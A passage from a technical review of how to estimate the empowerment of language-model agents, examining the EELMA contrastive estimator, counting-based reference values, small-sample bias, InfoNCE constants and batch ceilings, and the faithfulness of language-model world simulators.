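Comparisons between agents therefore need the same goals, starting states and temperature. Suppose one agent receives two goals and another receives four, and each goal requires going to a different door. The second agent can score 2 bits and the first only 1, even if both are the same model.

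### How the EELMA recordings were made

In Gridworld, Song and colleagues chose a random free square as the agent's destination on each run. In Tower of Hanoi, they randomized both the starting arrangement and the goal. For the Gridworld runs used to check EELMA against counting, the paper's main text gives the agent's starting position as the top-left corner, but the configuration in the appendix lists random starting positions.

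Those checks used 800 runs, with GPT-4o-mini playing Gridworld and Claude 3.5 Sonnet playing Tower of Hanoi. The comparison of different models and prompts used 1,600 runs on a four-by-four Gridworld with six movable boxes and 800 on Tower of Hanoi with four disks. Qwen2.5-72B, the largest open model used, took about 24 hours for the Gridworld runs and 12 for Tower of Hanoi on four A100 graphics processors, or about 54 seconds a run. Training the estimator took another four hours on one processor, so most of the computing went into collecting the data.

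These runs cover Tower of Hanoi much more fully than the larger Gridworld setting. In Tower of Hanoi, the 800 random starts average about ten for each of the 81 arrangements. The larger Gridworld setting has 57.7 million positions if the boxes count as distinct, and 80,080 if they are interchangeable. If each of the 1,600 runs lasted 20 steps, the agents would visit at most 32,000 positions. Most positions would never occur, and many of the others would occur only once. An estimate for this game therefore has to pool similar positions, and its accuracy depends on pooling the right ones.

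WebArena came with fewer than 200 tasks for each site in the experiment. Song and colleagues used the runs on the extra, model-written goals to estimate empowerment but left them out when calculating rewards, so the empowerment estimates and rewards being compared come from different sets of tasks. If the model-written goals were mostly easy lookups while the original tasks often required changes to the site, the empowerment estimate would partly reflect behaviour that wasn't counted in the rewards.

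The estimates were stable with about half of the recordings, which is good evidence that adding more runs of the same kind would change little. It is weaker evidence about different kinds of run, because both halves came from the same agents and the same sources of goals. An estimator that is consistently too high or too low can also be stable.

### The error from small samples

Counting tends to overstate information when there are few examples. Suppose a researcher restores a page, tries each of four actions ten times, and sorts the results into eight classes, and that none of the actions has any effect. The correct value is 0, but by chance some classes will turn up more often after one action than after another, and the formula counts these chance differences as influence.

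With $m$ actions, $r$ classes of outcome and $N$ rollouts in total, a standard approximation for the average error is

$$\frac{(m-1)(r-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}.$$

The approximation gives $3 \times 7 / (2 \times 40 \times 0.693) = 0.38$ bits here. It is rough for so few rollouts, and the exact average is about 0.47 bits if the eight outcomes are equally likely. Both figures exceed the 0.134 and 0.295 bits that Song and colleagues measured in Gridworld and Tower of Hanoi before any rewording, so an agent with no influence could appear more empowered than theirs.

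The error is inversely proportional to the number of rollouts, so 100 per action would reduce it to about 0.04 bits. A simple check is to repeat the calculation many times, shuffling the action labels among the rollouts each time. Shuffling removes any real connection between action and outcome, so the average of the shuffled results is roughly the estimate that chance alone would produce.

Sampling more later states from the same recorded runs doesn't add independent examples. If a researcher has one run for each of four actions and samples ten later pages from each run, the dataset has 40 entries but only four independent runs. If those runs happen to end up in different parts of a site, the first action seems to determine the destination, even if the agent changed course for unrelated reasons.

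The reference values used to check EELMA are also computed from counts, so they may contain some of this error. Suppose an arrangement in Tower of Hanoi occurs 100 times, the agent chooses among three moves, and each move could lead to any of 20 later arrangements. The formula gives an error of 0.27 bits, nearly as large as the average computed from counts. The actual error would be much smaller if the agents visited each arrangement more often, or if they usually made the same move and reached only a few arrangements. Unless we know the number of visits, agreement with these reference values is weaker evidence of EELMA's accuracy than agreement with values computed from exact probabilities would be.

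### From sampled outcomes to potential empowerment

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm takes a table of $p(s' \mid a)$ and finds the action probabilities that give potential empowerment. It starts with some choice of probabilities, usually equal ones, and calculates how often each outcome would then occur overall. For each action it computes

$$D(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a)\log_2\frac{p(s' \mid a)}{p(s')},$$

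which is large when the action's outcomes differ from the overall mixture. It then multiplies each action's probability by $2^{D(a)}$, rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and repeats.

Suppose three doors lead to three different rooms and a fourth leads to one of those rooms at random. If the agent chooses each door with equal probability, it reaches each room a third of the time. The first three doors each have $D = 1.58$ bits, and the fourth has 0 because its outcomes match the mixture. One update raises the probability of each of the first three doors from 0.25 to 0.3 and lowers the fourth's to 0.1. The mutual information rises from 1.19 to 1.43 bits, then to 1.53 after the next update, and approaches the maximum of 1.58 as the fourth door's probability approaches zero.

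Song and colleagues use the algorithm to find the maximum empowerment of each starting arrangement in Tower of Hanoi. They sample futures by making repeated moves, drawing how far ahead to look from a geometric distribution with $\gamma = 0.9$, and estimate the table from the results. They stop updating when the mutual information changes by less than a millionth of a bit, but this precision in finding the best probabilities can't correct errors in the table. The maximisation also makes the small-sample problem worse, because it favours actions whose outcomes differ by chance.

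Another difficulty arises if the later moves are random, as the description suggests. Random moves can undo the first one, whereas an agent with a plan tends to build on it. The calculated maximum would then apply only to an agent that chooses its first move and acts randomly afterwards. An agent that plans its later moves could in principle exceed this value, so the maximum wouldn't be an upper bound on the agent's effective empowerment.

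Earlier work has used sampling in place of the full calculation. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment without knowing the person's goal. In their gridworld, an assistant could move heavy blocks that trapped a simulated person. Du and colleagues scored a state by sampling 1,000 trajectories from it and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct final positions of the person and the blocks. This count can't exceed 1,000, so the score can't exceed about 10 bits, however many positions are within reach.

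Counting distinct states is of little use when positions vary continuously, because almost every rollout ends somewhere slightly different. For a simulated lunar lander, Du and colleagues instead ran random rollouts and measured the variance of the final states. They also tried this score, which takes less computation, in the gridworld. When the person was trapped in a corner, the assistant succeeded in all 100 trials using the count and in 99 using the variance, but the person needed an average of 8.8 steps with the variance, compared with 5.2 with the count. The variance still helped, but it led the assistant to less useful moves.

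Neither the count nor the variance separates what an agent controls from what happens by chance. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *AvE* (2020), one referee gave the example of a wheelchair that helps its occupant cross a street. The pedestrian crossing almost always leads to the other side, whereas crossing through traffic has many possible outcomes, so the variance would give traffic the higher score. The referee also thought that the earlier counting method behind the score applied only to deterministic environments. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the variance relies on noise being small and equally strong everywhere. Web pages don't meet that condition, so a page that shows random products would score higher than a settings page with four useful buttons.

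Random rollouts also miss outcomes that depend on a precise action. There are about 209 billion passwords of eight lowercase letters, so 1,000 random attempts at a login form will almost certainly all end on the same error page. That counts as one final state, which gives a score of 0 bits. An agent that has read the password on another page can log in with a single attempt.

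## Estimating empowerment by contrastive learning

EELMA replaces the table of counts with neural networks that learn to recognise which later observation followed a given step of a run. Song and colleagues took the estimator from Myers and colleagues, who developed it in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* to train assistants that raise a person's effective empowerment. Their networks also took the assistant's action as an input. EELMA drops that input because it deals with a single agent, and it adds a language embedding model that turns text into vectors.

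Empowerment depends on a ratio of two probabilities, and the method relies on this ratio being much easier to learn than the probabilities themselves. Nobody can calculate the probability of a 4,096-token web page, but a model can learn that a cart page is, say, eight times as likely after a click on "Add to cart" as it is in general.

### Picking the true future from a batch

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced InfoNCE, the training objective used to learn such ratios. For each recorded step, the training program collects $K$ candidate future observations, one from later in the same run and the rest from other runs. A network scores each candidate. The program exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total to get that candidate's share. If the exponentiated scores of four candidates are 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and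 the first is the true future, its share is 80 percent. Training adjusts the network to raise that share.

Let $x$ be what the network receives about the present, $y_1$ the true future, $y_2$ to $y_K$ the other candidates and $f(x,y)$ the score. InfoNCE maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{f(x,y_1)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(x,y_j)}}\right].$$

The best possible shares are the actual chances that each candidate is the true future. By Bayes' rule, these chances are proportional to $p(y\mid x)/p(y)$, which is how much more likely the candidate is given $x$ than in general. The best score is therefore

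$$f^*(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}+c(x),$$

as *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) explains. The term $c(x)$ can be any number, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score doesn't change the shares.

### The steps of EELMA

EELMA starts with triples of an observation, an action and a later observation from the same run. A pretrained embedding model converts each text into a vector, and a small trainable network compresses that vector. Other networks, called encoders, produce three vectors: $\phi(s,a)$ for the current observation and action, $\phi'(s)$ for the current observation alone, and $\psi(s_*)$ for the later observation.

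A score is the dot product of two vectors, which means multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. EELMA trains one score with the action and one without it, both with InfoNCE and both with the same $\psi$. After ideal training,

$$\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(s_*)=\log\frac{P(s_*\mid s,a)}{P(s_*)}-\log C_1,$$

$$\phi'(s)^\top\psi(s_*)=\log\frac{P(s_*\mid s)}{P(s_*)}-\log C_2,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are unknown constants. Subtracting the second line from the first removes $P(s_*)$, the overall frequency of that future, and leaves

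$$\log\frac{P(s_*\mid s,a)}{P(s_*\mid s)}+\log\frac{C_2}{C_1}.$$

The first term is the logarithm in the definition of effective empowerment. EELMA estimates the agent's effective empowerment as the average difference between the two scores over all triples. Averaging only over steps that share a state gives an estimate for that state, and averaging over steps that share both a state and an action gives state-action empowerment. InfoNCE uses natural exponentials, so dividing the result by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits.

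Song and colleagues' printed definition also multiplies the contribution of step $t$ by $\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.9$ these weights add up to 100, so applying the definition literally would give values about 100 times as large as an ordinary average. Their estimator takes the ordinary average, and the published figures are on that scale.

### Two rooms with four exits each

Suppose an agent spends half its time in each of two rooms. Each room has four exits, each leading to a different place that the agent can't reach from the other room. The agent uses the four exits equally often, so each of the eight destinations has an overall probability of ⅛.

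Once the room and the exit are known, the destination is certain. Its probability rises from ⅛ to 1, a ratio of 8, so the score with the action is 3 bits. If only the room is known, four destinations remain, each with a probability of ¼. The ratio is 2, so the score without the action is 1 bit. The difference is 2 bits, which is the information in a choice among four exits. The bit that EELMA subtracts comes from knowing which room the agent was in, not from its choice of exit.

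The same subtraction holds in general:

$$I(S,A;S_*)-I(S;S_*)=I(A;S_*\mid S).$$

### The leftover constants

Doubling the exponentiated scores of the four candidates, from 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 to 16, 2, 1 and 1, still leaves the true future with 80 percent of the total. The InfoNCE loss is therefore the same for both sets of scores, although each score is now 1 bit higher. If only the scores with the action rose by 1 bit in the two-room example, EELMA would report 4 − 1 = 3 bits instead of 2.

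Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, conclude that InfoNCE scores are unsuitable for calculating mutual information directly. A larger batch doesn't solve the problem, because the scale of the scores is undetermined for any number of candidates.

Myers and colleagues acknowledge the constants and point out that they don't affect the result in their application. They wanted to find the assistant behaviour with the highest empowerment, and adding the same amount to every option doesn't change which one is highest. But the constants do matter when the goal is to measure empowerment in bits. They can also distort a comparison between two agents if a researcher trains a separate estimator for each, because the two estimators may have different constants.

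Myers and colleagues also used a different training objective from the one in the EELMA paper. They trained their networks both to pick the true future for a given present and to pick the true present for a given future. In the ideal case, this leaves each score with one constant offset. The formula in the EELMA paper includes only the first task, so the offset can differ for every combination of state and action. One action could then look more influential than another purely because of its offset.

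Some results from the WebArena experiments are consistent with an offset that differs between seeds. Song and colleagues trained the estimator from three random seeds for each of 12 combinations of language model and website. The third seed gave the lowest value in 11 of the 12, and the averages for the three seeds were 0.51, 0.48 and 0.45 bits. Random errors in each estimate would not usually produce this pattern, whereas a different constant for each seed would shift all of that seed's estimates together. The three rounds of training may also have converged to different degrees, so the pattern doesn't prove that the constants are responsible.

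A researcher can remove the offset after training. For any state and action, the ratio $P(s_*\mid s,a)/P(s_*)$ averages exactly 1 over randomly chosen futures. If the exponentiated scores average 2 instead, every score is 1 bit too high, and that bit can be subtracted. Ryu and colleagues propose changing the training instead. They add an "anchor" answer, meaning that none of the candidates is the true future, and include batches for which this answer is correct. Doubling all the exponentiated scores would now reduce the anchor's share of the probability, so training fixes the scale. In their experiments, this version gave the most accurate estimates of mutual information.

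### Subtracting two lower bounds

The value of the InfoNCE objective has no leftover constant, because the constant cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The value is also a lower bound on the mutual information between the present and the future. Subtracting one InfoNCE value from the other might therefore seem safer than subtracting the raw scores.

However, the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a lower bound. In the two-room example, the correct values are 3 bits and 1 bit, so the difference should be 2 bits. Training that reaches 2.5 and 0.9 bits would give a difference of 1.6, which is too low, while training that reaches 2.9 and 0.6 would give 2.3, which is too high. *Conditional Mutual Information Neural Estimator* (2019) makes this objection to an earlier method that subtracted one estimate from the other.

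In an appendix, Song and colleagues call their estimate a variational lower bound. Neither way of subtracting justifies this description, so an estimate of 0.3 bits does not show that the true empowerment is at least 0.3 bits.

An alternative is to estimate the conditional information in a single step, as in *Neural Estimators for Conditional Mutual Information Using Nearest Neighbors Sampling* (2020). For an agent, this would mean choosing the other candidates from futures that followed similar states instead of from any other run. A network would then have to distinguish, for example, what happened after one click on the account page from what happened after other clicks there. The estimate's quality would depend on finding states that are truly alike, and a guest's account page may differ from an administrator's by only a single line of text.

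McAllester and Stratos, in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018), prove that any lower bound that holds with high confidence for every possible distribution can grow only with the logarithm of the number of samples. They suggest estimating two entropies and subtracting them. This estimate has no such guarantee, but it outperformed existing lower bounds on synthetic data. EELMA's accuracy must likewise be tested by experiment.

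### Negative estimates

A single step can contribute a negative amount, even though true empowerment is never negative. Suppose the left button normally turns the lamp red, but its faulty wiring gives the wrong colour one time in ten. A red lamp after a left press contributes $\log_2(0.9/0.5)=0.85$ bits. A green lamp contributes $\log_2(0.1/0.5)=-2.32$ bits, because the press had made green less likely. The average over many presses is 0.53 bits.

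With few examples, the average can fall below zero even if the network has learned the ratios perfectly. Two faults in five presses would give −0.42 bits. Errors in the learned ratios and the leftover constants can also push an average below zero. Song and colleagues attribute their negative values, including those for wrong passwords, to small samples and approximation error. Replacing negative values with zero would be a poor remedy because it would remove errors in only one direction and so raise the average.

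Overfitting tends to have the opposite effect. The score with the action uses more detail about each step than the score without it, so its encoder can memorise more of the training recordings. On those recordings, it may then pick the true future more often than the other score, even if the actions had no influence. Retraining with the actions shuffled among the recorded steps would measure the combined effect of these errors, as it does for counting.

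### The ceiling set by the batch size

The InfoNCE value cannot exceed $\log K$, because the sum in the denominator includes the numerator and the fraction is therefore at most $K$. Song and colleagues trained EELMA with a batch size of 256, so the limit is $\log_2 256 = 8$ bits if the whole batch supplies the candidates. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) derives the same limit for an application in physics, where it did not matter because the information was at most a few bits.

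A ceiling of 8 bits can be too low even though EELMA's estimates for whole agents are all below 1 bit. It applies to each InfoNCE value before the subtraction, and those values include all the information that the present gives about the future. Suppose there are 1,024 rooms instead of two, each with four private exits. The correct values are 12 bits with the action and 10 bits without it, so the difference is still 2 bits. With 256 candidates, both InfoNCE values come close to 8 bits and the difference almost disappears. The table gives the highest values that InfoNCE could reach.

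| Setting | With the action | Without the action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, correct value | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Two rooms, 4 candidates | 1.64 bits | 0.78 bits | 0.86 bits |
| Two rooms, 256 candidates | 2.98 bits | 1.00 bit | 1.98 bits |
| 1,024 rooms, correct value | 12 bits | 10 bits | 2 bits |
| 1,024 rooms, 256 candidates | 7.94 bits | 7.76 bits | 0.18 bits |

EELMA subtracts raw scores, which have no such ceiling and with ideal training would give the correct 2 bits in every setting. In practice, training would be difficult in the building with 1,024 rooms, because knowing the exit helps only if the batch contains another future from the same room, which happens in 22 percent of batches. In the rest, the room alone identifies the true future, so the network learns nothing about the effect of the exit.

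The information may exceed $\log K$ for web pages, as *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation* notes it probably does for inputs as complex as natural images. A web page often reveals which site, product or account the agent is dealing with, and the next few pages usually concern the same one. If the text that EELMA embeds includes the agent's task, the 182 original tasks for the shop's administration site could alone supply up to 7.5 bits. A network could then match most futures to the right run by their subject, without learning what the click did.

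One remedy is to include other futures from the same site and task among the candidates, so that the subject alone no longer identifies the correct one. The researcher would then have to adjust the formula, because the candidates would no longer be a random sample of all futures.

### Accuracy in Gridworld and Tower of Hanoi

Myers and colleagues mainly tested whether the estimator was useful. In a simulated kitchen where two players had to pass ingredients to each other in a cramped room, an assistant trained with it earned an average reward of 91, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random. This shows that the estimates helped guide the assistant, but not that their values in bits were accurate. Song and colleagues tested accuracy more directly by comparing EELMA's estimates with values obtained by counting.

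The five-by-five Gridworld had three versions. In the first, immovable boxes confined the agent to two squares; in the second, there was an open route between the immovable boxes; and in the third, boxes surrounded the agent but it could push them away. The counted empowerment was lowest for the confined agent, higher with the open route and highest with the movable boxes, and EELMA put the three in the same order. In Tower of Hanoi, both methods gave higher values when the disks were spread over several rods than when they were all on one, which fits with the larger number of legal moves in the spread-out positions.

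Song and colleagues also report a strong correlation across states between the counted values and EELMA's estimates. The estimates settled after about 10,000 training steps.

A correlation doesn't detect a constant error, because adding 0.2 bits to every estimate leaves the correlation unchanged. Other figures in the paper show how large the errors were. EELMA's average estimate was 0.149 bits in Gridworld, 11 percent above the 0.134 bits found by counting, and 0.223 bits in Tower of Hanoi, 24 percent below the 0.295 bits found by counting. In a separate comparison, which also included a language model asked to judge empowerment directly, EELMA's error was 0.7 to 28 percent.

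The errors for individual states were proportionally larger. The root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, was 0.056 bits in Gridworld (about 40 percent of the average counted value) and 0.158 bits in Tower of Hanoi (about 50 percent). EELMA is fairly good at finding the states where an agent has more influence, but its estimate for a single state may be far from the counted value. Sampling error in the counted values may explain some of the difference.

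Song and colleagues also compared the state-action empowerment of valid moves with that of invalid ones, such as walking into an immovable box or placing a large disk on a smaller one. Valid moves had higher average empowerment in both games (p < 0.001).

This result depends on looking several steps ahead. Suppose an agent tries four moves equally often, and three lead to different squares while the fourth runs into a box. One step later, all four outcomes are different, since only the blocked move leaves the agent in place, so each move gives 2 bits of information. But after the blocked move the agent chooses again from its old position, so its positions several steps later are much like those it usually reaches from there. For that move, the ratio of probabilities approaches 1 and its logarithm approaches 0.

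The comparison is a useful check that EELMA responds correctly to the effects of actions. But it only tests averages, and with enough recorded moves these will differ significantly even if the two groups overlap heavily. The test therefore doesn't establish how reliably the estimate for a single move shows whether that move was valid.

### Choosing and adapting the embedding model

EELMA can use a difference between two texts only if the embedding preserves it. Song and colleagues tested several embedding models on Gridworld observations that a language model had reworded. The table gives the root-mean-square error relative to the estimates from counting.

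| Embedding model | Parameters | Training of the embedding model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6-v2 | 22 million | LoRA | 0.034 bits |
| E5-Base-v2 | 110 million | LoRA | 0.045 bits |
| E5-Small-v2 | 33 million | LoRA | 0.054 bits |
| E5-Small-v2, separate test | 33 million | LoRA | 0.056 bits |
| E5-Small-v2, separate test | 33 million | None (frozen) | 0.107 bits |
| E5-Small-v2, separate test | 33 million | Last two layers, or all layers | Training collapsed |

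LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Using it roughly halved the error compared with the frozen model. The frozen model's error of 0.107 bits is about 80 percent of the average counted value in Gridworld, so an off-the-shelf embedding was a poor basis for measurement even in a very simple game.

A plausible reason is that general-purpose embeddings place texts with similar meanings close together, and descriptions of neighbouring squares mean almost the same thing. InfoNCE rewards the model for separating texts that lead to different futures. Adaptation could also separate the embeddings of a guest's page and an administrator's page if the recordings contain enough examples of what each role leads to, though there would be few examples for rare permissions.

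Training more of the embedding model's own weights caused training to collapse. Song and colleagues think this happens because the contrastive objective becomes unstable when the weights change too quickly. They suggest a different learning rate or batch size might prevent the collapse, and recommend LoRA as the default.

They also conclude that larger embedding models generally give better estimates. The evidence is thin, because it comes from two sizes of E5, and the smallest of the three models tested had the lowest error. All these tests used Gridworld, so they don't show which embedding model would work best for Tower of Hanoi or web pages.

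### The paraphrase test

Song and colleagues also applied EELMA to the reworded observations from both games to show that it works where counting fails. The average estimates are in an appendix, and the errors for individual states are in the main table.

| Method and wording | Gridworld: average | Gridworld: error | Hanoi: average | Hanoi: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, original text | 0.134 bits | reference | 0.295 bits | reference |
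| EELMA, original text | 0.149 bits | 0.056 bits | 0.223 bits | 0.158 bits |
| Counting, reworded text | 0.011 bits | 0.302 bits | 0.082 bits | 0.438 bits |
| EELMA, reworded text | 0.155 bits | 0.048 bits | 0.025 bits | 0.127 bits |

Rewording clearly had little effect on EELMA's average in Gridworld, but the test was fairly easy. The language model had instructions to vary its vocabulary but keep the coordinates exactly as given, so EELMA had to ignore phrases such as "nestled comfortably" and use the numbers. A short program that extracted the coordinates would have made the counting method work on the reworded text too.

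The two figures for reworded Tower of Hanoi don't fit together. An average of 0.025 bits is 0.270 below the counted 0.295. Yet the main table gives an error of only 0.127 bits, which is lower than EELMA's error on the original text. If $e$ is the error in a state, then

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[e^2]}\ \ge\ |\mathbb{E}[e]|,$$

so an average shortfall of 0.270 bits implies a root-mean-square error of at least 0.270, provided both averages cover the same states with the same weights. Every other pair of figures in the table satisfies this condition.

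The paper doesn't explain the mismatch. One average may count every arrangement of disks equally while the other gives more weight to those the agent visited often. In that case EELMA must have failed worst in the most common arrangements, which would be a problem for an average over an agent's actual behaviour. The figures may also come from different rounds of training, or one may be wrong. The estimate and number of visits for each arrangement would settle the question.

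The appendix of the paper's 2025 version claimed that EELMA "effectively handles" varied language. The ICML version contains the same averages but says that EELMA handles varied language only partially and that its estimates degrade substantially in Tower of Hanoi. The main text of the ICML version still presents the errors of 0.048 and 0.127 bits as evidence of robustness in both games.

According to the averages in the appendix, rewording the descriptions lowered EELMA's estimate in Tower of Hanoi by nearly nine-tenths, and counting came closer to the correct figure. Some rewordings garbled the position, which may explain part of the drop, since no estimator can recover information that is missing from the text. The appendix suggests that descriptions with many interdependent parts may need more careful rewording or further adaptation of the embedding model.

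Web pages also have many interdependent parts, and their text varies too much to calculate reference values by counting. The evidence that the WebArena estimates are accurate therefore comes from the two games. A small hosted shop with a few products and user roles could serve as an intermediate test. A researcher could calculate the reference value by counting states in the shop's database and give EELMA only the text of the pages.

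## Using language models to simulate outcomes or judge empowerment

EELMA learns from recorded runs, which contain little about actions the agent rarely takes. A language model can help by acting as a world simulator, which predicts the observation that would follow an action in a given state. This makes it possible to estimate the outcome of making a payment or deleting an account without doing either. A language model can also read a description of the state and rate the agent's empowerment directly.

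### From candidate actions to a number

The simulator procedure has four steps:

1. Collect candidate actions for the current state, either by sampling the agent repeatedly or by asking a model for options.
2. Give the simulator the history so far and one of the actions, and have it write what follows. Repeat this several times for every action.
3. Group the futures that mean the same thing for the purpose at hand.
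4. Count how often each group follows each action, turn the counts into probabilities, and compute the mutual information.

Suppose an agent working in a company's computer system has just read an email that appears to contain an administrator's password. The agent has three possible tool calls, and the simulator generates ten futures for each. The researcher groups the futures by what the agent can access afterwards. The counts are invented.

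| Tool call | Same access as before | Payroll files | Administrator access |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_help("payroll")` | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| `request_access("payroll")` | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| `login("admin", password)` | 2 | 0 | 8 |

If the agent makes each call equally often, the three outcomes occur 16, 6 and 8 times in 30, so the uncertainty about the outcome is 1.457 bits. Once the call is known, the remaining uncertainty is 0 bits for the search, 0.971 for the request and 0.722 for the login, or 0.564 on average. The mutual information between call and outcome is therefore 1.457 − 0.564 ≈ 0.89 bits. Using the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to find the call probabilities that maximize it raises it only to 0.90 bits.

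If the agent actually searches 80 percent of the time and makes each of the other calls 10 percent of the time, its effective empowerment is 0.55 bits. The contributions of the individual calls are 0.22 bits for the search, 1.55 for the request and 2.24 for the login. The login's contribution is the highest because it usually leads to an outcome that is otherwise rare.

The choice of candidate calls limits the empowerment estimate. Three calls can carry at most 1.58 bits, and a call left off the list contributes nothing. If an agent takes an action one time in a hundred, ten samples will miss it about 90 percent of the time. Asking a model for varied options may turn up the rare action but doesn't show how often the agent would choose it, so such a list is more suitable for estimating potential empowerment.

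If a researcher asks for ten different futures in a single reply, the model is being told to vary them, so the counts no longer represent frequencies. Requesting each future separately avoids this, but thirty futures in three groups still carry a small-sample error of about 0.1 bits. To look further ahead, the agent and the simulator have to take turns. The agent chooses each action from a simulated observation, so an early mistake affects everything after it.

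To estimate empowerment, Song and colleagues used what happened later in real runs rather than having a language model simulate it. They tried a language model only as a judge.

### Representational empowerment

A paper that combines language models with a quantity called empowerment might seem to be an example of the simulator procedure. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, define representational empowerment as

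$$\max_{p(u)} I(U; Z_T \mid Z_0),$$

where $U$ is a sequence of edits that an agent makes to its own model of the world and $Z_T$ is what it has after those edits, including a library of concepts that it carries from one task to the next. The measure is high when the agent can reliably reach many different models by editing the one it has. This can differ from ordinary empowerment: an agent locked in a cell could still have many ways to revise its ideas.

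In the planning experiment, a language model proposes new symbols, such as a predicate or a type of action. The program makes plans with and without each symbol, carries them out in the environment, and keeps the symbol if it lets the agent achieve enough additional goals to justify adding it. The outcomes come from carrying out the plans, so the language model doesn't simulate them. The resulting score also doesn't estimate the agent's control over its environment.

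Dai and colleagues also compared the two measures in an experiment where 70 people worked out how the properties of some flasks affected one another. Representational empowerment best predicted how finely participants chose to measure the flasks, while ordinary empowerment best predicted which flask and property they chose to change. This supports treating the two as separate quantities.

### Why plausible futures can give a wrong estimate

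Mutual information depends on how much the outcomes of different actions overlap, and a simulator can get this overlap wrong even when every reply it writes is plausible. Suppose the counts for the three tool calls match the real system exactly. A simulator that always writes the most likely reply would then approve every request and accept every login. Each call would have a different outcome, and the estimate would rise from 0.89 to 1.58 bits.

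The table gives this case and four other errors, assuming that the agent chooses equally among the actions.

| What the simulator gets wrong | Correct value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| It writes only the likeliest result of each of the three calls | 0.89 bits | 1.58 bits |
| It accepts the administrator's password eight times in ten, but the password has expired | 0.40 bits | 0.89 bits |
| It invents different products for four searches that really find nothing | 0 bits | 2 bits |
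| It ignores which of two passwords the agent types and accepts both, though only one works | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| It mixes up the results of two working buttons one time in ten | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |

Invented variety raises the empowerment estimate when it makes actions look different, as with the four searches, but lowers it when it makes the result of one action less predictable, as with the buttons. Grouping outcomes helps if the variety is irrelevant. For example, the invented products don't affect the estimate if the researcher counts only permissions.

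Missing a failure raises the estimate when the failure would have given several actions the same result. For example, after the password expires, trying to log in leaves the agent in the same place as searching. But when two actions differ because one fails and the other succeeds, missing the failure lowers the estimate.

Ignoring arguments removes information. If $N$ is the name of the call and $G$ its arguments, the information divides into two parts:

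$$I(N,G;S'\mid s)=I(N;S'\mid s)+I(G;S'\mid s,N).$$

The second part is zero if the simulator treats all arguments alike. For a function that transfers money or assigns roles, this part could be nearly all of the agent's influence.

Even a well-calibrated simulator can get empowerment wrong. Suppose an agent has two passwords, exactly one of which works, and nothing in the transcript reveals which. A well-calibrated simulator gives each a 50% chance of working, so the estimate is 0 bits. On the real system, the choice of password determines the outcome, so the empowerment is 1 bit. The estimate is wrong because the calculation treats the simulator's uncertainty about which password works as randomness in the environment.

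### How faithful current simulators are

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to simulate five text environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), an online shop (WebShop) and a collection of tools (StableToolBench). The training data for the first four came from tens of thousands of runs by GPT-4o. They scored a prediction as correct only if it exactly matched the text the environment produced next.

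They also tested whole runs by having an agent work inside the simulator and then replaying its actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate on replay divided by the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment from the start. The last two columns below describe a trained Qwen2.5-7B.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples: exact matches | Trained simulator: exact matches | Trained simulator: consistency ratio |
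|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 48.9% | Single calls only |

Exact matching is too strict when the same situation can be worded in several ways, as in TextWorld, so the ratio is more useful there. In WebShop, the ratio averaged 0.67 with this simulator and 0.76 with the other, a trained Llama-3.1-8B. The main difficulty was inventing search results without access to the catalogue. When the simulation began from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. This suggests that one could estimate empowerment by running harmless calls, such as searches, for real and simulating only the risky ones.

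The simulators were less reliable with weaker agents, whose actions differed more from GPT-4o's. For GPT-4o-mini in SciWorld, training on 4,000 runs by GPT-4o alone gave a ratio of 0.49, while training on the same number of runs by four agents gave 0.81. An empowerment estimate also requires the simulator to handle actions that the agent would seldom take, and a simulator trained only on the usual behaviour of one competent agent is likely to handle them poorly.

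The consistency ratio can hide large errors because it compares totals. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of simulator on 200 WebShop tasks with the agent Qwen3-8B. The agent solved 29 tasks in the real shop and 24 when the researchers replayed its simulated runs. The ratio was 0.83, but only 10 tasks were in both groups.

Their other results point to a possible problem with the grouping step. They removed the product the agent needed from a shop page, and in a separate test removed only irrelevant content. On BERTScore, a measure of textual similarity, the page without the needed product scored closer to the original (0.974) than the page without the irrelevant content (0.859). GPT-4o made the same mistake when asked to judge the pages. A researcher who groups futures by general similarity could therefore put two outcomes in the same group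 even though the agent is stuck in only one of them.

Huang and colleagues trained simulators to preserve the agent's next decision instead. A separate, fixed language model calculates how likely the recorded next action is after the real page and after the simulated one, and the simulator gets a higher reward the closer the two values are. This raised the number of tasks preserved from 10 to 14 of the 29. It also reduced false successes in TextWorld, where the very small agent Qwen3-0.6B solved none of 200 real tasks but appeared to solve 85 in the original simulator and 19 in the retrained one. The original simulator was too easy, so an empowerment estimate that relied on it would miss failures.

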